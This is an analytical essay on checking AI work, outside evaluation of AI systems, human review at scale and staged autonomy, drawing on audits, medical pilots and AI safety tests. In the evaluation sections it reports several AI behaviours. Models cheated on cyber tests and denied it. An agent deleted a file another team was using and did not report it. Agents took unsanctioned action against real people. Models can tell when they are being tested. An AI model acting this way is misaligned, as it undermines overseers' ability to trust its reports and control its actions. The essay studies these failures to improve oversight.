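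Critics think the approach moves the problem elsewhere. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world, and would rather spend the effort analysing threats directly. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the proposal to the models engineers use for buildings and bridges, but notes that the proposal aims for far stronger guarantees. Ammann largely accepts that the problem moves, writing that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then need to audit carefully.

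Moving a problem can still be worthwhile if it becomes smaller, and in the Riemann case it became far smaller. The model of a diabetic patient requires much more trust, because illness, exercise or a blocked tube can change how the body responds, and no proof can show that the modeller thought of everything. A certificate would still rule out one source of failure, software that does the wrong thing even when the patient behaves as expected.

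### Why a police summary has no certificate

Ammann lists hospital triage, in which staff decide who needs care first, as one possible application. A proof could show that, given certain staffing levels and arrival rates, no patient with chest pain waits more than ten minutes for a nurse. It could not show that a particular man with chest pain can safely wait, because that depends on the state of his arteries, which nobody can deduce from his record. If doctors treat him at once and he recovers, they may never learn whether he could have waited.

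Intelligence summaries raise a further difficulty because people may disagree about what a correct one looks like. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a summary might accurately list four police visits to a couple's home but leave out a neighbour's report that the husband had threatened to kill his wife. Checking each sentence against the file would reveal no error.

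An AI's explanation of its own answer is no substitute for a certificate. Multiplying two proposed factors always reveals whether they are wrong, whereas a wrong summary can still come with a convincing explanation. Relins and Birks cite research showing that language models often give coherent reasons that do not reflect how they reached the answer.

Relins and Birks argue that to recognise an error in an AI's analysis, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out. If she already knows it, she did not need the AI, and working it out repeats the labour the AI was supposed to save. They conclude that it is "incoherent" to expect both the full saving and meaningful oversight. They want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI operationally until someone has developed ways to evaluate it for each kind of task.

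People do seem to face the dilemma in practice. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the results, which they found inefficient. They then proposed checking only cases where mistakes seemed likely or harmful, such as unusual answers or failing grades.

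### Checking part of the work

Under that proposal, a reviewer may be able to avoid the dilemma by checking part of an answer without redoing all of it. Suppose an officer would need five hours to read and summarise a 200-page file. An AI produces a summary with 20 claims, each linked to a page. If she takes 30 seconds to check a claim against its page, she can check all 20 in ten minutes. This will expose most invented or distorted claims.

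It will not expose omissions, so she also reads 20 pages at random, which takes another half an hour. If the AI left out a theme that appears on ten of the 200 pages, she has about a two-in-three chance of finding it. If it left out the threat to kill, and that appears on only one page, her chance is 10%. She has saved more than four hours and will probably catch most kinds of error, but she will probably miss an omission confined to a single page, which may be the error that matters most.

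Spot checks save even more time. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes one at an AI conference that tried out AI-written reviews of research papers. The organisers picked 100 reviews at random and used software to look for invented citations. If a sample of that size contains no errors, the true error rate could still be 3%, because at that rate about one sample in 20 would contain none. At 3%, 300 of 10,000 police summaries would be faulty. A spot check can help a manager decide whether to keep using a tool, but it does little for someone whose file was not in the sample.

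Relins and Birks thus overstate the dilemma. Institutions can have part of the saving and part of the oversight, and for many documents that is a good compromise. The dilemma remains serious where one missing fact could change the decision. It is also hard to reserve full checks for important documents, because a document's importance may emerge later. As Relins and Birks note, a supervisor may end up reading a routine incident summary when deciding whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

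### One AI checking another

Many companies hope to avoid the labour of checking AI work by giving it to a second AI. Oreskovic (2026), in *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*, reports that the head of an AI company, speaking on a panel, compared this to a newsroom, where one agent writes and another edits. She stressed that the two should be separate systems because "You don't want AI to grade its own work".

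Separation helps only if the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. In general, the rate at which both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the rate at which each misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The second term is the joint rate minus the product of the separate rates, the same quantity that *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses to measure shared errors between AI judges. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

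A checker that misses 10% of errors would let 100 out of 1,000 through. Adding a second checker with the same miss rate would reduce this to 10 if the two checkers' misses were independent, but only to 55 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5, because the second checker would then miss 55% of the errors the first had missed.

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors. After accounting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers to these questions only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies.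 Choosing a checker from another company is therefore sensible, but it removes little of the overlap.

This distorts the scores that models give each other, because a model acting as judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. That underrating is a problem for anyone who plans to use an older, more familiar model to check a stronger new one.

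Other known biases may lead AI judges to prefer an answer because of its position in a list, because it is longer, or because they wrote it themselves. Shuffling the answers helps with position bias, but errors that judges share are harder to remove. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had recent models judge essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers against written criteria, with 5,003 judgements in all. One judge was Jev, a cheap model that only picks from a list of permitted verdicts. When Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human verdict, the language models gave the same verdict as Jev 96.0% of the time. Independent errors would have produced 50.3% agreement.

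Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated what would happen if Jev passed its doubtful cases to a language model. Even with the best possible threshold for doubt, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. More expensive models did not help either. Most of the models marked more strictly than the human raters, so some of these shared errors may only be differences in how the scale was applied. But a second judge that applies the scale in the same way as the first still adds little.

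### Critics that point to the mistake

An AI checker may be more useful if it gives people something they can check themselves. A good criticism, like a factor of a large number, is hard to find but quick to verify. If a critic reports that a paper's conclusion contradicts one of its tables, an editor can check this by looking at the table.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviewers on 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 of the reviewers' comments. The AI's comments were more often correct, significant and well supported than those of the top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers also raised valid points that the humans missed. However, their comments overlapped with one another far more than the human reviewers' did, so an editor gains more by adding one AI reviewer to a human panel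 than by replacing the panel with several AIs.

The scientists in that study had the expertise and time to tell good comments from bad. The health workers in Nigeria, who lacked a physician's training and uninterrupted time, did barely better than chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which it was hard to give useful help to people judging the output of an AI they knew was right most of the time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on reviewing AI output use artificial tasks, so even good results may not carry over to an ordinary office.

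For the police file, a force could ask a second model to find passages that the summary should have mentioned and give their page numbers. The officer would read those passages instead of 20 random pages. She could then find the neighbour's report in a minute and see that it mattered without trusting either model. But if the second model also failed to recognise the report as a threat, it would not direct her to that page. To learn how often this happens, the force would need someone to test the models on files with known omissions.

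## Does evaluation by outsiders show whether a system can be relied on?

A police force that wants to know how often its software leaves out a threat could test the software itself, ask the supplier, or bring in an outsider with no stake in the result. Outsiders have exposed systems that performed much worse than their makers said. But they can rarely show that a system is safe to leave unsupervised, because evaluators often depend on the organisation they are evaluating and ruling out rare failures takes a huge number of tests.

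An outsider can examine the system before anyone uses it, for example by running the software on 500 old files in which experienced officers have already found every threat. Once it is in use, she can check a random sample of each month's summaries against the files. She can also examine the organisation, checking whether the force logs errors, gives officers time to check summaries and would withdraw the tool if it got worse. Software that passes the first examination may later fail on a new kind of file, and a force can use excellent software badly.

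### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence on what makes outside evaluators honest comes from pollution audits of factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm, which the plant chooses and pays. The rules limited how long a firm could audit the same plant and required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, and auditors who cheated could lose their certificates. But plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples properly cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

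In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year trial of a different system. Working with the state regulator, they randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and kept the old rules for one. In the other, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

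Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of plants just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% in the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. Plants responded by reducing their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some cheating continued. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, while the colleges' readings put 14% there.

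The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. A plant can offset higher pay with a bribe if nobody repeats the readings, and repeated readings do little if auditors still win business by being lenient. The audits also went to a regulator with a record of acting on violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

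### Who chooses, who pays, who sees and who publishes

Most evaluation of advanced AI resembles Gujarat's old system more than its new one, because developers usually decide who may test a model before release. Apollo Research (2026), which does such testing, notes that several companies have voluntarily given some outside organisations access. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing result may not get access next time, even if nobody threatens her.

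In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence. He argues that its rules on employment don't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard does require evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can at least criticise that policy.

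One such policy shows how hard it is to find independent funding. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 this non-profit evaluator received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce took no revenue from the companies, had carried out no paid evaluations, and refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. Still, an organisation that could lose 38% of its income has a reason to avoid offending its donors. Disclosure lets readers allow for this incentive but does not remove it, just as auditors in Gujarat reported false readings even though it was well known that the plants paid them.

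Access matters as much as money, since an evaluator who sees only what the public sees may miss the worst problems. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a non-profit, describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

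Closer access may also make evaluators more sympathetic to the company. Duflo and colleagues mention research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. More encouragingly, the auditors in their own study became much more honest when their incentives changed. But embedded evaluators at an AI company have no equivalent of the engineering colleges that repeated the auditors' measurements.

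An evaluator also needs the right to publish, including when the company dislikes the result. Anthropic says that METR will publish its risk assessments. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a dangerous capability could help criminals. METR addresses this in its report on the four companies by stating that, except where noted, nothing removed from the published text was important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that was due for revision, it published both its original and updated reviews and explained the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed as the company changed the report.

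### An alarm that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases

Hospitals can sometimes evaluate a product without the supplier's permission, because they have the patients' records. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, offers a model that raises an alarm when a patient seems likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

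A common measure for such models is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Random scoring would give 0.5. Epic had reported figures of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. At the alarm setting they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It raised alarms for 18% of all stays, and only about one alarm in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

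Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Changing the alarm setting can reduce missed cases while adding false alarms. It could not have closed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures, though, because the measure used for both covers every setting.

In 2022 Epic overhauled its sepsis model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients. A later Michigan study of the original model (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) suggested why it could look better than it was. The model scored 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and did about as well as a coin toss on predictions made before doctors had started to act on their own suspicions. Its inputs included signs of what doctors were already doing, so it was partly detecting their concern and could score well in a test while telling them little they didn't already know.

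The overhaul also limits what an outsider's study can show. If every hospital trains its own version, a good result in Michigan is weak evidence that the product works at a hospital in Texas, which would need its own test. Michigan's researchers worked at a hospital that used the product, had the data and were free to publish. A small hospital may not have the staff to run such a study.

### Hiring audits that few employers posted

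New York City tried to make outside evaluation compulsory. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 21/30, or 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. The audit doesn't have to test whether the tool picks good employees. The auditor must not have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in it, but the employer or the supplier can still choose and pay the auditor.

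For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace a human decision or substantially assist it, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer can argue that its recruiters have the final say and that the software counts for no more than other factors. A tool may therefore be exempt from outside scrutiny because a human nominally makes the decision.

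The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Their review was a check on the city's inspectors, as the engineering colleges' work was on Gujarat's auditors. The department had also relied on complaints, but it received two in about two years. Job applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so few can complain.

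### What outside testers find in the most advanced models

Governments now run some of the most demanding tests. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so it doesn't need AI companies' money, but it needs their cooperation to test a model with its safeguards removed. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network so far, which it designed with strong security and without deliberately leaving a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

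Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice seems right, because criminals can also attack companies whose networks nobody is watching.

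Tests like this are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. A success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that models solve harder tasks when the institute raises the limit on computing. With a higher limit, GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken into Zero Energy.

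Testing can be dangerous too. The same list of updates includes an incident during a routine evaluation in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute disclosed the incident itself and has since tightened its security. Few universities or small companies could test such models safely, which narrows the choice of evaluators.

Other tests measure whether a model does its work honestly. The institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A model that cheats can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

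In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 17 tests, whose questions the company keeps private so that developers cannot train their models on them. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

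A buyer choosing between those two models learns something important from the comparison that they probably could not have learned from the companies' advertising. But keeping the questions private also makes the test harder for others to repeat, so buyers have to trust Gray Swan. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can assess advanced models rigorously and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

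More evaluations of the companies themselves should follow in the United States. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, which signed the Accord, is working with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR.

Such audits should be an improvement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. But if each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the audits will share the main weakness of Gujarat's old system. The government could follow the trial by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund that the companies finance, and having a separate institution repeat a random sample of the tests, as the engineering colleges did. Random assignment would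 be harder than in Gujarat because so few auditors are qualified.

### What a clean record can prove

Even a perfectly honest evaluator can run only so many tests. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests reveal no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. A failure rate is hard to reconcile with a clean record if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting *e*^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The highest failure rate that fits the record reasonably well is therefore

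*p* = 3/*n*.

By the statistical *rule of three*, a system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. An agency that uses it to make 10,000 decisions a day could then make ten errors a day. To bring that limit down to one error a day, the evaluator would need 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in the first 3,000 would raise the limit to about 16 errors a day.

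Far fewer tests are enough to show that something is dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in 12 out of 12 attempts. By the exact version of the same formula, its true success rate could be as low as 78%. The estimate is imprecise, but a company with a similar network would have little more reason to feel safe at 78% than at 100%.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real cases. The 3,000 test files might all be typed and in English, while a tenth of the real ones are handwritten or translated. The system could then fail on every unusual file, and the test would not show it. An evaluator can add unusual cases, but only of the kinds she thinks of.

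Average scores can hide this sort of weakness. Suppose an agent cheats in 20% of runs in one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the other 24. Its average is 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. A firm whose work resembles the one bad scenario should expect cheating in about 20% of runs, 25 times the average. Repeating a question can also reveal failures that a single attempt misses. A system might always be right on 80% of questions and be right only half the time on each of the others. It would score 90% with one try per question, but if asked each question five times, it would be right every time on only about 81% of them. For a benefits office, the second figure may matter more, because two claimants with the same circumstances should get the same answer.

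Advanced models can also increasingly tell when someone is testing them, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the policy research group IAPS. Developers use test results to decide whether a model is safe to release, so a model that behaves differently during tests could undermine those decisions.

A result may also go out of date. In 2024 the AI Security Institute said independent evaluation provides a "snapshot" of a system, and developers now replace their systems quickly. Gray Swan's tracker lists five new model reports dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Three cover versions of Google's Gemini 4, of which Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Hydrogen in 18.6%. An agency that approved Neon and later switched to Hydrogen would be relying on a test of a different product. Even when the software stays the same, the cases can change, as the British researchers found when they had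 to recalibrate Google's breast-screening software for new patients.

Checking outputs in use avoids several of these problems. If outsiders check a random 100 of the agency's 10,000 daily decisions, they will cover 3,000 in a month. Finding no errors in those would support the same limit of 0.1%, but for real cases and the current version of the software. The system also could not behave better on the checked decisions, because outsiders would choose them after they were made. But a bad system does real harm before anyone notices, so sampling cannot replace testing before use. Rare disasters remain a problem either way, because a month's sample would probably contain none.

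All of this assumes that the people checking can recognise an error. Relins and Birks doubt that police officers can check AI summaries without redoing the work. They see a related problem for evaluators, which is that open-ended writing often has no agreed standard of correctness, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that the system will do well on the next. They cite research which found that AI-written code often passed automatic tests but was still unfit for use, even though code is much easier to test than a police summary.

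An outsider can test whether an AI summary invents facts or leaves out a threat that she planted in the file, because these questions have right answers. To judge whether the summary is otherwise good enough, she has to ask experienced officers. If two officers disagree on 15 files out of 100, their verdicts cannot establish that the software fails on only one of the 100. Using a second AI as the judge would make the verdicts more consistent, but it might repeat the first one's mistakes. The force would do better to find out why its officers disagree, since some may be noticing omissions that others have missed.

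## What is left of human authority when machines act faster than people can review?

If an agency's software makes 5,000 decisions a day and a proper review takes six minutes, reviewing them all takes 500 hours of work a day. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day can review 60 decisions, so the agency would need 84 reviewers. If it has ten, they can spend 43 seconds on every decision, or six minutes on each of 600 and leave the other 4,400 unreviewed. They can therefore have real authority over only about 600 decisions a day, though they may have formal authority over all 5,000.

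American health insurance shows what happens when an organisation still requires a person to sign off decisions that software makes faster than people can review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the patient's diagnosis with the treatments Cigna considered acceptable for it, and doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. The rejections took the doctors about 100 hours in total, enough time to give five minutes each to 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of them. Cigna replied that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, although a patient could still end up with the bill. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to proceed.

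### Approving a plan or approving every step

An insurance claim involves a single decision, but an AI agent may spend hours searching files, running programs and sending messages to complete one task. Each step depends on what the agent found earlier. Its user can approve the plan at the start or approve each step as it comes.

Users can approve an agent's plan quickly, but the agent can still make mistakes when it carries out a good plan. The agent in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's file could have begun by proposing to find large files, check whether anyone needed them and delete those nobody did. Most people would approve that plan, and the mistake came later, with one particular file. If a plan has 50 steps and the agent has a 99% chance of carrying out each one correctly, independently of the others, there is about a 40% chance that at least one goes wrong. *AI Agents Push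 Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced software developers nevertheless treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Requiring people to approve every step catches less than it could, because they get used to the prompts and click through them without reading. The Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), notes that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both make agents, told the US government that this "approval fatigue" is a core weakness. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

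Approval rates alone cannot show whether someone reads the requests they approve. If a developer gets 150 approval requests a day from an AI agent and should refuse three of them, a perfect reviewer approves 98% and someone who never reads anything approves 100%. An employer looking at a week's figures would struggle to tell the two apart. Reading all 150 for 20 seconds each would take 50 minutes. If the agent asked only about the ten riskiest steps, the developer could spend three minutes on each and finish in half an hour, though she would then depend on whatever picked the ten.

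### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that lack of time is only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user is trying to get her own work done while also checking that the agent acts safely. The agent produces reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results faster than she can read them, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. The less she does herself, the less she knows about the state of the work and the weaker her own skills become.

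Training could also create a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signals of what users approve. A tired user approves confident, easily skimmed summaries, so training on her approvals could produce more of them without anyone intending it, making careful review even less likely.

The account of overload and habit is convincing, and it fits the insurance figures. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that overseeing damages people's ability to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment, and some of the evidence they cite is about people who handed over a task, such as writing an essay with a language model, rather than people who checked an AI's work. The feedback loop is also a hypothesis. They note that developers are moving from human feedback towards feedback from AI, which would weaken this loop but also remove a human check on training.

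Anthropic's measurements of how people use its agents, as summarised by Bengio and colleagues, show that experienced users more often let the agent proceed without asking than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. The agents stop to ask more often as tasks get harder. Experienced users seem to be turning from gates into switches, in Baum and Laux's terms. This may be a sensible use of limited attention, but counting interruptions does not show whether people interrupt at the right moments or how many harmful steps they let pass.

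Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Either way, an institution can limit the number of decisions that reach a person without first determining how much their abilities decline.

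### Choosing what reaches a person

The Singapore Consensus accepts that people cannot approve every action. Its tenth principle calls for human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Singapore's own framework for agents calls for asking a person in four cases: when the stakes are high, when an action cannot be undone, when the agent behaves unusually, and when a limit set by the user applies.

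A rough calculation shows which actions a person should review. If a proposed action is wrong with probability *p*, a reviewer catches a fraction *c* of errors and the error would cost *L*, review prevents an average loss of *pcL*. Review is worthwhile when that amount exceeds the cost of the review. If *p* is 1%, *c* is 60% and a review costs $5, a person should review the action if a mistake would cost more than about $833. The threshold is higher if reviewers also reject good actions. *L* is lower when an action can be undone, so a mistaken payment that an agency can recover for $50 may not need review, but deleting the only copy of a patient's record does.

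Somebody or something still has to estimate the stakes before the agent acts. An agent that doesn't recognise a file as important won't ask before deleting it. A threshold on single actions also doesn't limit the total effect of many small ones. If only payments over $1,000 need approval, an agent can make twenty payments of $900 and spend $18,000 without asking.

Spending and permission limits work even when nobody is paying attention. A cap of $2,000 a day limits the loss from payments to $2,000 a day, however badly the agent reasons, and an agent that can read a database but not change it cannot delete anything in it. The agent must not be able to change these limits itself. They also restrict only the actions their designers thought of, so a spending cap will not stop an agent from emailing a confidential file to the wrong person.

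Products now combine several of these controls. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's version lets a person either approve an action or take it over and change the details. Being able to change the details is useful because a reviewer often knows that an action is nearly right, and rejecting it would waste the work.

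In *batch review*, the agent finishes a whole unit of work before showing the user all the changes together. A user who would have clicked through 40 separate edits to a contract can then see that together they removed a condition. This works best if nothing takes effect until the user approves it, or if the user can reverse everything. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that a person can undo each group at once. That would work for edits to a document, but not for actions such as sending an email, which can't be undone.

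### What a daily sample reveals

When an agency has applied its thresholds and limits, thousands of routine decisions may still take effect without review. It can check a random sample afterwards. With 5,000 decisions a day and an error rate of 1%, there are 50 errors a day. Reviewing 2% means 100 checks, and each error has a 2% chance of being among them. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

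1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The agency will therefore find at least one error on about 64% of days, if its reviewers recognise every error they look at. On average, they will find one error a day and the other 49 will go uncorrected.

Sampling is also slow to reveal rare errors. A fault that affects one decision a day has a 1-in-50 chance of turning up in each day's sample, so it goes unseen for 50 days on average. The chance that it is still unseen is 36% after 50 days and about 5% after 150, by which time it has affected 150 people. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the errors they look at, the average wait rises to 83 days.

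The reviewers would also need time to notice a common error becoming more frequent. If the error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, they would find about two errors a day instead of one, but they would often find two by chance even at the old rate. They would need about two weeks of samples to be reasonably sure the rate had risen, and the software would make about 700 extra errors in that time.

Random checks are most useful alongside targeted ones. If the agency can identify a group of decisions in which 10% are wrong, checking 60 of them a day would find about six errors. It could use its other 40 daily checks on a random sample of all decisions, which would find fewer errors but might reveal a kind that the targeting missed. Complaints also help if the people affected can recognise a mistake.

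### Loosening review in Utah

Staged autonomy applies these methods in sequence. The Singapore Consensus says an agent should earn greater autonomy through its record rather than receive it by default. Utah is trying this approach with prescriptions.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, October 2026) reported that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. The AI works from facial photographs and structured medical data, and can choose only from treatment pathways approved in advance. It serves only adults, offers only treatments applied to the skin, and excludes severe acne. These limits matter as much as the doctors do, because they rule out many of the worst mistakes before any review.

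ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages.

| Stage | What the physician does | What happens to a wrong prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | The physician can stop it |
| Up to 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day | The patient may have it for about a day before anyone notices |
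| After that | Reviews a sample each week | It stands unless it is in the sample or the patient complains |

Only the first stage requires a physician's approval before a prescription reaches the patient. Utah is considering a law that would make the difference between prior and later review explicit. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft from November 2026 defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before that patient receives it. Sampling, later checks, and review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time would not count. A system that prescribes without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like Nolla's, and whoever controlled it could face malpractice claims as a health care provider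 would.

From the second stage on, the physician has authority only over the next prescription and over whether the system keeps running, which the term "physician oversight" does not make clear on its own. That may be enough for a mild acne cream, since a day's delay in correcting most mistakes does little harm, but not for a drug that could kill someone with the first dose.

An earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, suggests that stages need not follow one another quickly. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The second version is safer, because a good record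 with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence that the AI will handle antidepressants well.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, which summarises the pilot about three months in, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with clinicians as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk", but outside testers found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. In April, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot because, it argued, a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in November.

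### What should trigger a step forward

A fixed number of patients is easy to write into a contract, but reaching it proves little by itself. If the first 100 prescriptions contained no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 prescriptions without a serious error. A state that will accept at most 1% should therefore not move on after 100, unless it has other evidence or later reviews would catch the errors in time.

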